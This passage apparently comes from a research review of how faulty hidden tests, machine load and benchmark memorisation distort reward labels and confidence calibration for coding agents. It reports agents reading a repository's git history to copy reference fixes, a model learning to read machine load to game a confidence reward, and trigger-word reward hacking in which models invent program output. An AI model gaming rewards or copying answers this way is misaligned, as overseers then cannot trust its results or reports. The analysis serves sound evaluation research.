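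Developers can reduce the second problem by basing the limits on what the gold patch needs. Buchanan and colleagues allow at least 1.5 times the resources the reference solution and the tests use. Anthropic found that letting containers use up to three times their specified resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, with no significant change in scores. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran tasks with a lot of spare capacity and then chose limits that did not affect the results.

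### Why a model might learn to predict machine load

If slow machines cause failures, a model can improve its forecasts by detecting when its machine is slow. It can check how long its commands take or look up the processor load.

Suppose half of the machines are busy, and the hidden tests time out on 30% of working patches there but on none elsewhere. A model that knows its patch is correct and ignores the load does best by stating 85% confidence, which earns an average self-assessment reward of 0.873. If it checks the load, it can state 70% on busy machines and 100% on the others, which raises the average to 0.895. Its confidence in the same patch would then depend on what other jobs were running, which doesn't help a developer decide whether to merge it.

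This prediction is based on the incentives, and researchers have not observed it in training. The effect is probably strongest when the hidden tests run in the agent's own container, as they do in *MCP-Universe RL*. If the tests run on a separate machine with spare capacity, the agent can infer little about the result from the load it sees.

On SWE-bench, giving the containers five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 percentage points, so memory limits probably cause fewer wrong labels there than on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic also saw pass rates vary with the time of day, though it did not measure this formally.

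### A procedure for more reliable labels

A developer can prevent many of these errors by checking each task before training and keeping better records during it:

1. **Fix the environment.** Build a container, pin the version of every package and cut off live network access. Li and colleagues serve packages from a frozen copy and replay recorded responses from websites. Setting the container's clock to the date of the original fix should prevent most failures caused by dates.
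2. **Run the gold patch repeatedly.** Use different random seeds and test orders, on the machines that will do the grading. About 60 runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the suite wrongly fails the gold patch less than 5% of the time.
3. **Run the unmodified code just as often.** Every fail-to-pass test should fail each time. If a task's only such test passes on 10% of these runs, an empty patch has up to a 10% chance of passing.
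4. **Remove unreliable tests or tasks.** *SWE-Milestone* (2026) removes any test that gives different results across three runs and keeps the rest of the suite. This saves tasks, but the median SWE-bench task has only one fail-to-pass test, and without it nothing checks the fix.
5. **Rerun disputed results.** These include crashes, timeouts and failures in tests that seem unrelated to the patch. Run the gold patch on the same machine at the same time, and if it fails too, repeat the grading later. Rerun a random sample of passes as well, because rerunning only failures can only turn fails into passes.
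6. **Store the result of every test in every run,** along with the running time and the reason for any crash. A single pass or fail for the whole suite does not show whether one unrelated test caused the failure.
7. **Score confidence against the observed pass frequency.** If a submission passes a share f of its runs, the self-assessment reward becomes 1 − (c − f)².

The choice of which submissions to rerun should not depend on the model's stated confidence, because the model could then improve its chance of passing by claiming to be sure. Suppose a developer gave two extra runs only to failed submissions with high stated confidence, and accepted any pass. Working code that wrongly fails 20% of runs would pass 99.2% of the time if the model stated high confidence, but only 80% of the time if it didn't.

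Using the pass frequency as the label rewards the model for recognising unreliable code. If the buggy median function passes five of ten runs on lists of random length, a model that states 50% earns the full reward of 1. With a single run, the same answer would earn 0.75.

The extra runs may be practical. When Li and colleagues trained a model with ordinary GRPO, running the tests took 9.4 of the roughly 100 seconds spent on each batch of 64 attempts. Running every suite three times would have lengthened training by about 19%.

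### What repeated runs cannot fix

Running a test suite repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of the pass rate but does not remove bias. If a suite wrongly fails working code on 20% of runs, the measured pass rate for that code approaches 80% as runs accumulate, and the developer still has to repair the suite or correct the score for the known error rate.

Tasks that run cleanly before training can also break months later. Buchanan and colleagues found that changes in packages, websites or other outside resources had broken 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 after its release. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that containers don't prevent all such changes, so developers should keep rerunning the gold patches throughout training.

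Rerunning the tests does not help with persistent errors. In the Flipt task, whose tests require the wrong behaviour, correct code would fail ten runs out of ten. That 0% pass rate would look like stronger evidence of a bug than a single failure.

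## What if the model remembers the benchmark instead of judging its code?

If a model saw a task's accepted fix during its original training, it can write that fix from memory, state 95% confidence and pass the hidden tests. It then receives a self-assessment reward of 0.9975 without having assessed its code.

Language models train on huge collections of public text and code. Each SWE-bench task's issue, gold patch, tests and maintainers' discussion are online, and the benchmark's dataset republishes most of them. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when such material ends up in a model's training data.

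The effect depends on what the model remembers. In the Pylint task, a model that recalls the gold patch can write working code without understanding the problem. A model that recalls the tests knows what the grader will check, so it can correctly predict that its code will pass even when it knows the code is broken in ways the tests don't check. Keeping the test files out of the container doesn't prevent this. A model that has never seen the task may still know the function get_annotation from later versions of Pylint and use the name without connecting it to any test.

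### Copying the fix from the repository's history

An agent can sometimes look up the fix instead of remembering it. Git, the software that most projects use to track changes, keeps every saved version of the code in a folder next to the current files. SWE-Bench Pro's containers included each project's full history, so the gold patch was in that folder. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's audit found Claude models reading it.

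*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, explains the mistake in the original setup. The setup reset the files to the version before the fix but left the repository's later history in place. Agents with network access could also download the repaired code from GitHub.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the change without giving a reason. The Decoder reports that the company considered the benchmark too easy to game, because some models had copied solutions from the repository history. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark a month later because of the broken tasks.

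A developer can fairly easily keep an agent from finding the gold patch in the repository's history or online. CAIS moves the real history to a hidden folder until grading, gives the agent a new repository with a single saved version, and blocks GitHub's addresses. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a container with no network access and no history from after the issue. CAIS warns that stronger models may find other ways around its fixes. These precautions matter more in training, because an agent that finds the gold patch and states 95% confidence earns a combined reward of 1.9975, and reinforcement learning will make the search more common.

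### OpenAI's memory probe

Researchers have no similar way to remove what a model already remembers, so they have to test for it. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details, and could vary its questions, the other model's instructions and the opening words of that model's answer.

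After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much in the strong cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models had memorised at least some of the benchmark:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier. It gave details of the issue, in which Django accepts usernames that end in a line break, and the correct change to two text patterns, with the right line numbers.
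- Claude Opus 4.5 received a short description of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the method, quoted a comment from the code word for word and reproduced the four lines that the fix removed.
- GPT-5.2 received the identifier of another Django task and part of a sentence from the issue. It named the method and wrote the new condition from the gold patch, which stops a login attempt if the username or password is missing.

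GPT-5.2's answer adds the same lines as the gold patch but in a different place, although OpenAI describes it as the exact gold patch. Django's login code first looks for a username under the name "username", then under the name the website uses, which may be "email" if people log in with an email address. The gold patch adds its check after both steps, but GPT-5.2 adds it before the second, so its version would turn away a user whose email address arrives under the name "email". A model can therefore remember a fix well enough to be confident and still get it wrong.

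The probe shows that the models hold this information, but not how often they use it. GPT-5 had the answers and pressed the models hard to produce them, which doesn't happen in an ordinary coding task. OpenAI also doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered.

Some of the evidence comes from ordinary attempts. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, about 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was the Django edit_only task described earlier, where GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter dated from Django 4.1 or 4.2 and that the code it was given might be older. A few of the other 30 solutions could be lucky guesses, but probably not all of them.

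OpenAI also ran its contamination checks on SWE-Bench Pro and found some cases, but they were much rarer and less serious. No model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word.

### How much do models remember?

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models remember of SWE-bench Verified. Experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it the repository. Every model tested produced, for more than 65% of tasks, specific details that the experts had not yet revealed. That figure includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which it might have done from general knowledge of Django. For more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests, which is much harder to explain without memory.

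*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models only the code just before a change and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these passages may be short enough to guess.

Recall also varies a lot among newer models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents rebuild whole programs from a written specification, then compares their code with the public original in overlapping runs of 12 code symbols. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of these runs matched the original on 24 to 30 tasks. Eight other models did not reach that level on any task.

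*SWE Atlas* (2026) found the opposite on tasks where an agent restructures code. Passing solutions from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 shared little text with the gold patches. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model that remembered only a function name or a test would also write a patch that looks mostly new.

### Why memory looks like good judgement

During training, a model could learn that its code reliably passes when a task is familiar. High confidence on those tasks gets nearly the full self-assessment reward, so training gives little incentive to learn the slower method of running the code on unusual inputs. This shortcut doesn't work on a company's private code, where every task is unfamiliar. The model might become cautious there or keep stating 95% confidence, and pass rates on remembered tasks can't show which it will do.

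Training can produce the same shortcut on tasks that were never public. A model that repeatedly attempts the same few thousand tasks receives a label each time, so it could learn which ones it usually passes. Developers should therefore measure calibration on tasks the model did not train on.

Memory also hides overly strict tests. In the higher estimate from earlier, strict suites fail 55% of working patches. If a model remembers the required names for 80% of these tasks and always passes those, only 11% of its working patches fail. A developer who measured *b* with this model would conclude that the tests were mostly fair. Audits that start from failed attempts, as OpenAI's did, would also have fewer failures to investigate. The false fails would return as soon as the developer added projects the model didn't know.

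### Calibration that falls apart when split

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 tasks, the model remembers half of them, and the labels are all correct. These numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Passes on all tasks | Passes on remembered tasks | Passes on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 540 of 600 (90%) | 396 of 400 (99%) | 144 of 200 (72%) |
| 50% | 200 of 400 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |

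Expected calibration error is zero over all 1,000 tasks but 0.13 on the new tasks alone. A developer who merged every patch rated 90% would expect one in ten to be broken, but on new code more than one in four would be.

AUROC also falls, from 0.75 on the full set to 0.65 on the new tasks, because part of the model's apparent skill at ranking patches came from recognising tasks it had seen.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic has done something similar by leaving tasks with signs of memorisation out of Claude Opus 4.7's main scores. Measuring calibration separately on tasks with and without such signs would reveal the problem in the table.

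The developer then has to decide which tasks count as remembered without using the model's confidence or results. Sorting by results would put the passes in one group and the failures in the other, and the model would look badly calibrated in both, regardless of what it had remembered. Sorting by task date is safer, and so is using a memory probe run before the model attempts the task. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes running a task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will be the same each time while real reasoning varies. That seems less reliable for small bugs, because if a task has one obvious one-line fix, a model that works it out will also give the same answer every time.

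### Testing on tasks the model cannot remember

The simplest check is to use tasks created after the model's training cutoff, the date of its most recent training data. SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench keep adding recent issues for this purpose. Chen and colleagues point out that such collections are small and cover a limited range of issues. Tasks that are new today may also be in the next model's training data.

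New tasks can also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model. If its confidence had been too high on the newer tasks, the cause could have been either their greater difficulty or the model not having memorized them.

Private tasks stay useful longer. SWE-Bench Pro has two further sets of tasks that are not public, according to AI Engineer, which runs a conference on building software with AI. Epoch AI describes how Datacurve took another approach with its DeepSWE benchmark. Datacurve wrote 113 tasks from scratch for real projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects, so there is no public fix for a model to remember. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its main index on private tests or withheld answers.

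But secrecy makes auditing harder. Outsiders found the strict and weak suites described earlier because they could read the tests. A developer who trains on private tasks can still read the tests, but has to find the faults without outside help.

Renaming avoids the difference in difficulty, because the task stays the same. Chen and colleagues gave the files, classes and functions in each repository new names; for example, Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Their software translated the agent's commands and finished patch back to the original names, which let them run the original tests. They also reworded the issue, reordered functions within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did.

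With all the changes combined, pass rates for the four models fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues tested the model with the largest drop only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline in pass rates, while rewording the issue made almost no difference.

GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate did not change on the 110 newer tasks, which suggests that the altered code was not simply harder to work with. But the sample is too small to settle this. The model solved only 19 of those tasks, so a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant four or five fewer solved, and chance could hide a difference that small.

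Chen and colleagues measured pass rates but did not ask for the model's confidence in its code, which a developer could easily do. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6% after the changes. A model that judges its own code well should lower its average confidence by about the same 11 points. If its confidence barely moved, the developer would know that the model had not detected the decline in its code.

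### Breaking the remembered fix

A more direct check is to change the code so that it should fail and see whether the model's confidence falls. GPT-5.2's misplaced login check would make a good example. A developer could confirm that the gold patch passes a test with an email login and the misplaced version fails it, then show both to a model. Both add the same lines, so a model that only recognises the familiar condition would rate both highly, while one that follows the code should rate the misplaced version much lower.

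This asks the model to rate code it did not write. To test self-assessment, the developer could instead change the request. If the issue now says that the website must allow logins without a password, the remembered condition, which blocks them, is wrong. A model that submits it anyway with 95% confidence is relying on memory, while one that states 10% has at least noticed the conflict. The developer would have to write new tests for the new request. Some changes should also leave the remembered fix correct, so that a model cannot score well by doubting every altered task.

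### Isn't knowing the library a skill?

Some of this memory is useful and legitimate. A programmer who has worked with Django for years finds bugs in it faster than a newcomer. In one Django task, Chen and colleagues' renaming increased the agent's actions from 37 to 217, but the agent submitted the same patch. The familiar names had mainly shortened its search. Renaming removes this legitimate advantage along with any memory of the fix, so the drop in pass rates probably exaggerates how much the models depend on remembered answers.

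Artificial Analysis has a sensible rule for agents with internet access. An agent may read a library's documentation to write a solution, but it scores zero if it fetches the task's reference solution, even if it rewrites the answer in its own words. A judge model can enforce this by reading the log of the agent's actions. The log doesn't show what a model recalls from memory, so researchers need other ways to distinguish knowledge of a project from knowledge of a task.

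Liang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate memorization of the benchmark from familiarity with its projects. They gave models an issue and the project's name, with no code, and asked which file needed changing. If familiarity alone explained their accuracy, the models should have done about as well on newer issues from the same projects. Among issues that mentioned no file paths, o3 named the right file for 70% of SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 50% of the newer ones, barely better than its 47% on other popular Python projects.

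Human reviewers had picked the Verified issues partly for clarity, which may have made them easier. But o3 also scored 63% on older SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set, so clarity probably explains only part of the gap. Most of o3's advantage seems to have come from the old tasks rather than from knowing the projects. Changes to the projects since then could account for some of that advantage.

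For self-assessment, whether the model's knowledge is fair matters less than whether its confidence is accurate on the work developers will give it. Someone building websites with a current version of Django benefits from a model that knows about edit_only, and new issues from Django projects would be a reasonable test of its confidence. But a maintainer adding an unreleased feature needs a model that can judge code it has no memory of.

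## Can measured overconfidence be trusted when the tests are flawed?

A calibration study of coding agents usually compares a model's stated confidence with the share of its patches that pass hidden tests. If the tests reject working code, a model that judges its code accurately will look overconfident. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues published the clearest measurement of overconfidence on repository tasks, using SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI judged about 30% of that benchmark's tasks to be broken.

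### What the agents predicted

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt the same 100 randomly chosen tasks. For each attempt, other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work from the issue and the repository, during the work from the attempt so far, and afterwards from the finished patch. One variant of the final review prompted the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

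| Model | Patches that passed | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after the work | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. Estimates made after the work had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT (95% interval 0.46 to 0.70), 0.55 for Claude (0.42 to 0.67) and 0.51 for Gemini. Estimates made before the work did slightly better for all three models, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53, but with only 100 tasks the differences could easily be due to chance.

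Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before work began, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could guess the exact name Chromium uses for the setting. Another agent estimated 82% after reading the finished patch, which then failed the hidden tests. The failure alone doesn't show whether the patch used a wrong name that broke the feature or differed harmlessly from the gold patch.

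Estimates made during the work fell as the attempts went on. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, 10 points below its pass rate. It fell more in attempts that went on to pass (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points), so the drop was not a useful sign of failure.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped more. On an OpenLibrary task, a standard reviewer gave a one-line patch that added a field to a list an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the code further and found that a later function would still leave the field out, so it gave the patch 25%. That patch also failed the tests, and this failure probably reflects a real fault in the patch, because the reviewer identified a specific bug. Across all tasks, the bug-hunting prompt cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66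 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at roughly twice the cost per review.

For GPT, though, the prompt lowered confidence by almost the same amount on patches that passed (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points), so the model became less confident without getting better at spotting failures. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to observed results, worked much better, reducing the error to 0.01. But with an AUROC of 0.58, such a curve mostly just moves every estimate close to the average pass rate of 35%. If the true success rate is higher than 35%, the rescaled estimates are too low, even though their measured error is almost zero.

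### Later measurements

Results for other models are more mixed. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models attempt about 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and state their confidence at the end of each attempt.

| Model | Patches that passed | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 0.83 | 0.18 |
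| Qwen3.5 397B | 40% | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 0.79 | 0.11 |

These models ranked their patches far better than the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested. Some of that may be real progress, but SWE-bench Verified is also the benchmark that models have memorised most, and recognising a familiar task raises AUROC. *GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports an average AUROC of only 0.56 for smaller open models on five coding benchmarks, two of them from the SWE-bench family. The paper averages the confidence a model stated at every turn, so its result is weaker evidence of how well the model can judge a finished patch.

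Some newer models overrate their own code, while others underrate it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to score their own work from 0 to 100 on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their results on the hidden tests by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But its programs scored 96.8% on average, so it could have overrated itself by at most about 3 points on average. The agents' scores for their own work estimate the quality of a program, not the probability that it is correct.

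Overconfidence also appears on a benchmark with different tests, where faults peculiar to SWE-Bench Pro can't explain it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model overestimated its success.

### How much of the gap could come from the tests?

Kaddour and colleagues asked the final reviewers whether a patch was correct, then scored their answers by whether the patch passed the hidden tests. When a correct patch fails flawed tests, this scoring therefore counts against a reviewer that judged it correctly.

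In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw this effect on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, measured calibration improved for most agents.

Nobody has regraded the patches from the SWE-Bench Pro experiment in this way, but combining its results with OpenAI's audit gives a rough limit on how much the tests could understate success. This calculation appears in neither work. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, the models failed all 30, and all those failed patches actually worked. True success rates would then be 30 percentage points higher than the pass rates.

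| Model | Estimate after the work | Pass rate | Highest true rate if 30% of tasks are broken | Highest true rate if 34.1% are broken | Share of failed patches that must work to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% | 69% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

If 30% of the tests were broken, all three models would still be overconfident, though Claude by only 4 points. OpenAI's human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken, and at that rate Claude's overconfidence would disappear.

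If 30% of all 731 public tasks are broken, a random sample of 100 would usually contain between 22 and 38 broken tasks. With 38, GPT's gap would also close, but Gemini would still be 17 points too confident. Each pass rate would also have a margin of error of 8 or 9 points if applied to the whole benchmark.

The assumptions are extreme, because models probably pass some broken tasks, and some of the code that fails on them really is wrong. OpenAI's count also includes tasks with low test coverage, which can pass incorrect code and make overconfidence look smaller than it is. If a tenth of GPT's passes were false and all of its failures were real, its true success rate would be 31.5% and its overconfidence gap would grow from 38 points to about 41.

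The share of faulty tasks could still exceed 30%. OpenAI reviewed only the 286 tasks (39%) that an automated filter flagged, and its four main categories of fault do not include errors in the grading software. When Dan and colleagues later repaired the benchmark, more than half of the fixes changed only that software. If similar errors affected the February results, true success rates could be higher than the table allows.

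A less extreme estimate assumes that 10% of passing patches are wrong and 30% of failing patches are correct. The first rate is close to the 11% estimated earlier from the patches that Wang and colleagues checked. The second is less certain. On SWE-bench Verified, about 35% of failed patches passed after Aggarwal and Hu loosened strict tests, or about 18% after allowing for broken code that the looser tests let through. On SWE-Bench Pro, the small model trained by Liu and colleagues solved about 290 tasks in the original version and 450 in the repaired one. The 160 extra tasks are 36% of its original failures, but clearer instructions must account for some of them. A rate of 30% is therefore plausible but probably too high.

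With these rates, the true success rates would be 51% for GPT, 43% for Gemini and 46% for Claude. GPT would be 22 points too confident instead of 38, Gemini 34 instead of 55, and Claude 15 instead of 34. The overconfidence in the final reviews therefore looks real, but flawed tests could account for a third to more than half of the measured amount.

Smaller effects are less certain. Under the same assumptions, Claude's average of 47% after looking for bugs would be almost exactly right, instead of 20 points too high as in the published figures. Its average of 17% late in the work would be 29 points too low instead of 10. The low calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified is also hard to interpret. If 30% of its failures were false, those false failures would make up 12% of its attempts, which is about as large as its entire measured error of 0.11.

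### How wrong labels hide good judgement

Test errors can also make a model look worse at telling good patches from bad ones. Let u be the share of passes that are wrong and v the share of failures that are right. (These differ from the error rates a and b, which are shares of incorrect and correct submissions.) Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, derive a general result for mislabelled groups, which in this case becomes

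measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − u − v) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The formula is easy to check by sorting the pairs that AUROC compares. With u = 0.1 and v = 0.3, there are three kinds:

- In 63% of them (0.9 × 0.7), the patch that passed works and the one that failed doesn't. These comparisons measure what they should.
- In 3% (0.1 × 0.3), it is the other way round, and good judgement lowers the score.
- In the other 34%, both patches work or both are broken. The model's confidence can't favour the better patch, so these comparisons average 0.5.

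A model that knew exactly which patches worked would then score only 0.80. GPT's measured 0.58 would correspond to a true value of about 0.63, since its margin of 0.08 over 0.5, divided by 0.6, is 0.13. Claude's 0.55 would become 0.58, and Gemini's 0.51 would become 0.52.

The correction also widens the uncertainty. GPT's interval of 0.46 to 0.70 becomes 0.43 to 0.83, before accounting for any doubt about u and v, so the true value could be anywhere from slightly worse than chance to fairly good.

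The formula assumes that test errors are independent of the model's confidence once true correctness is known. Among broken patches, for example, the model must be no more confident in those that pass than in those that fail. This assumption is doubtful, because the tests and the model may both miss a subtle bug. False passes would then get high confidence, the measured AUROC would be higher than the formula predicts, and the correction would overstate how well the model judges its patches. Vague issues would have the same effect if they both lowered the model's confidence and led to false fails.

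*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives some reason to expect such shared blind spots. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 Django patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, each at three levels of effort. Of these patches, 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, yet every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every level. The sample included no patches that had failed the original tests, so the study can't show whether wrong patches that pass those tests are harder to catch than ones that fail them.

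### What a study needs to publish

A calibration figure depends on both the model and the test suite. To separate their effects, readers need to know how often the suite was wrong on that model's patches, because the suite's error rates, u and v, change with the model and the benchmark.

The most useful data to publish are all the patches, each with its task, stated confidence and individual test results. Other researchers could then regrade the patches whenever someone repairs the tests. For the many SWE-Bench Pro tasks where only the grading software changed, they could do this without running the models again. Where the instructions also changed, someone would have to judge the old patches against the original wording, because the models wrote them for that version of the task.

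A study should also have people check a random sample of both passes and failures, without seeing the model's confidence. Checking only the cases where the model and the tests disagree would bias the result, because every correction would favour the model. Shen and colleagues avoided this by rechecking all 90 labels against written rules. They changed 11, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. The experiment by Kaddour and colleagues produced 300 patches, few enough for reviewers to check them all. A sample of about 80 failures would be enough to estimate v to within roughly 10 points. Reporting the errors separately for high- and low-confidence patches would show whether the AUROC correction applies.

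Reviewers will still disagree about what some issues require, so studies should report their main results under both stricter and looser readings. Shen and colleagues found that Opus accepted 67% of wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. But for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Without those 32, the evidence no longer supported a benefit from high effort for any of the three models. That may be partly because only 23 wrong patches remained, but readers who saw only the main result would not know how much it depended on disputed labels.

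Readers also need the exact wording of the question and the number of attempts at each task. With one attempt per task, a model can get a good AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard. Hathidara therefore also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and tests simple predictors that ignore the stated confidence. In recorded games and shopping tasks, predictors using only the number of steps so far and the length of the output had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86. On two of the three sets of tasks, they predicted success better than the trained model's confidence did.

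## What happens in training when the tests are wrong?

None of the studies covered here trains a model's stated confidence on deliberately weakened hidden suites. That experiment would show directly whether faulty tests teach a model to misjudge its own code. In the closest experiments, the faulty tests set only the task reward, so any conclusion about self-assessment is an inference.

Most of these experiments use a form of GRPO, which reinforces the attempts at a task that score above their group's average.

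### The same training with weak and strong tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two training arms on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 generated tests per task. One arm was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. The arms were otherwise identical. Both used a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same 250 training tasks, and both ran for 400 training steps with each of five random seeds. The whole experiment was repeated with small models from DeepSeek and Meta.

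The weak tests inflated the training score, giving the arm that used them 8.37 percentage points more reward, but did no measurable harm to the model's coding. On 292 tasks outside the training set, scored with the extra tests, that arm did 0.20 points worse (90% interval from 0.42 better to 0.74 worse).

The gains from training were small, though. Both arms improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.74 points would be a quarter or more of the gain.

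A small audit before training predicted which tasks' weak tests would reward suspect code. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each task, and the audit measured the share of solutions passing the weak tests that failed the extra tests. Across tasks, that share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training (0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models). On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

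A review of these 2,821 programs, all of which the study calls false positives, found real bugs in only 47.57% (95% interval 36% to 61%). In the rest, the extra tests rejected acceptable code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required an unstated convention or timed out. The estimate was 69% in the first version of the review and fell as the review uncovered more faults in the extra tests. For the other two models, the shares with real bugs were 45% and 63%.

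The share of suspect passes did not grow over the 400 steps, or in new runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Meta models. The evidence for no growth is good for the DeepSeek model, but the statistical test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points for Meta's. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the wrong output was at least as common among their passing-but-suspect programs as after training. The study concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones.

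This is only partly comforting for self-assessment. The errors can distort a confidence report without growing, because the model gets a wrong label every time it makes its usual mistake on a weakly tested task. The model could also learn which tasks have weak tests, though it would have to learn this without the stronger tests that the audit used.

### Can a model recognise its own false passes?

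A model cannot learn to report different confidence for its broken and working programs if it cannot distinguish between them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* includes two relevant measurements.

The first uses the probability that a trained model assigns to the text of each program. After matching programs by length, this probability separated false passes from genuine ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.54, and training had barely changed that figure. This is expected because false passes and genuine ones earn the same task reward. But the result is little evidence about stated confidence, which these models never had to give.

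Two larger models judged programs by reading them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separated the small models' false passes from their correct programs with an AUROC of about 0.89, but scored only 0.62 on its own code. MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.79 on the small models' code and 0.64 on its own. When the two models judged each other's code, the scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.64, so favouritism does not seem to explain the lower scores. The bugs that remain in a stronger model's passing code are apparently harder for either model to spot.

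Even those modest scores may have little to do with finding bugs. Around four in five of the false passes had no correct program for the same task to compare with, so the judges may mostly have recognised which tasks were likely to produce false passes.

If this carries over to self-assessment, a model trained on faulty labels would more easily learn which kinds of task it tends to pass than which of its bugs the tests miss.

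*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who trained models on coding tasks with planted loopholes. The models' assessment of their own correctness was the first component to shift, which suggests that self-assessment may be quick to change.

### When a model can trigger a pass

When the MBPP models passed weak tests with incorrect code, the errors were ordinary mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model can produce a false pass at any time.

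Gupta and Joshi's models solved sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs, the checker also accepted any answer that contained a particular word. They report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a sound checker, 64.3% when the word "Certainly" was enough to pass, and 0.6% when the word was "python".

With "Certainly", the models opened their answer with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote a short program and made up its output, in one example giving −33.054 instead of 79.637. Because every such answer earned the full reward, training replaced a working method with one that produced wrong answers.

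Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended most on how often the untrained model already used the trigger and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common triggers associated with wrong answers caused collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear. Triggers associated with right answers usually led to a plateau, because the model had nothing left to learn from once every answer passed.

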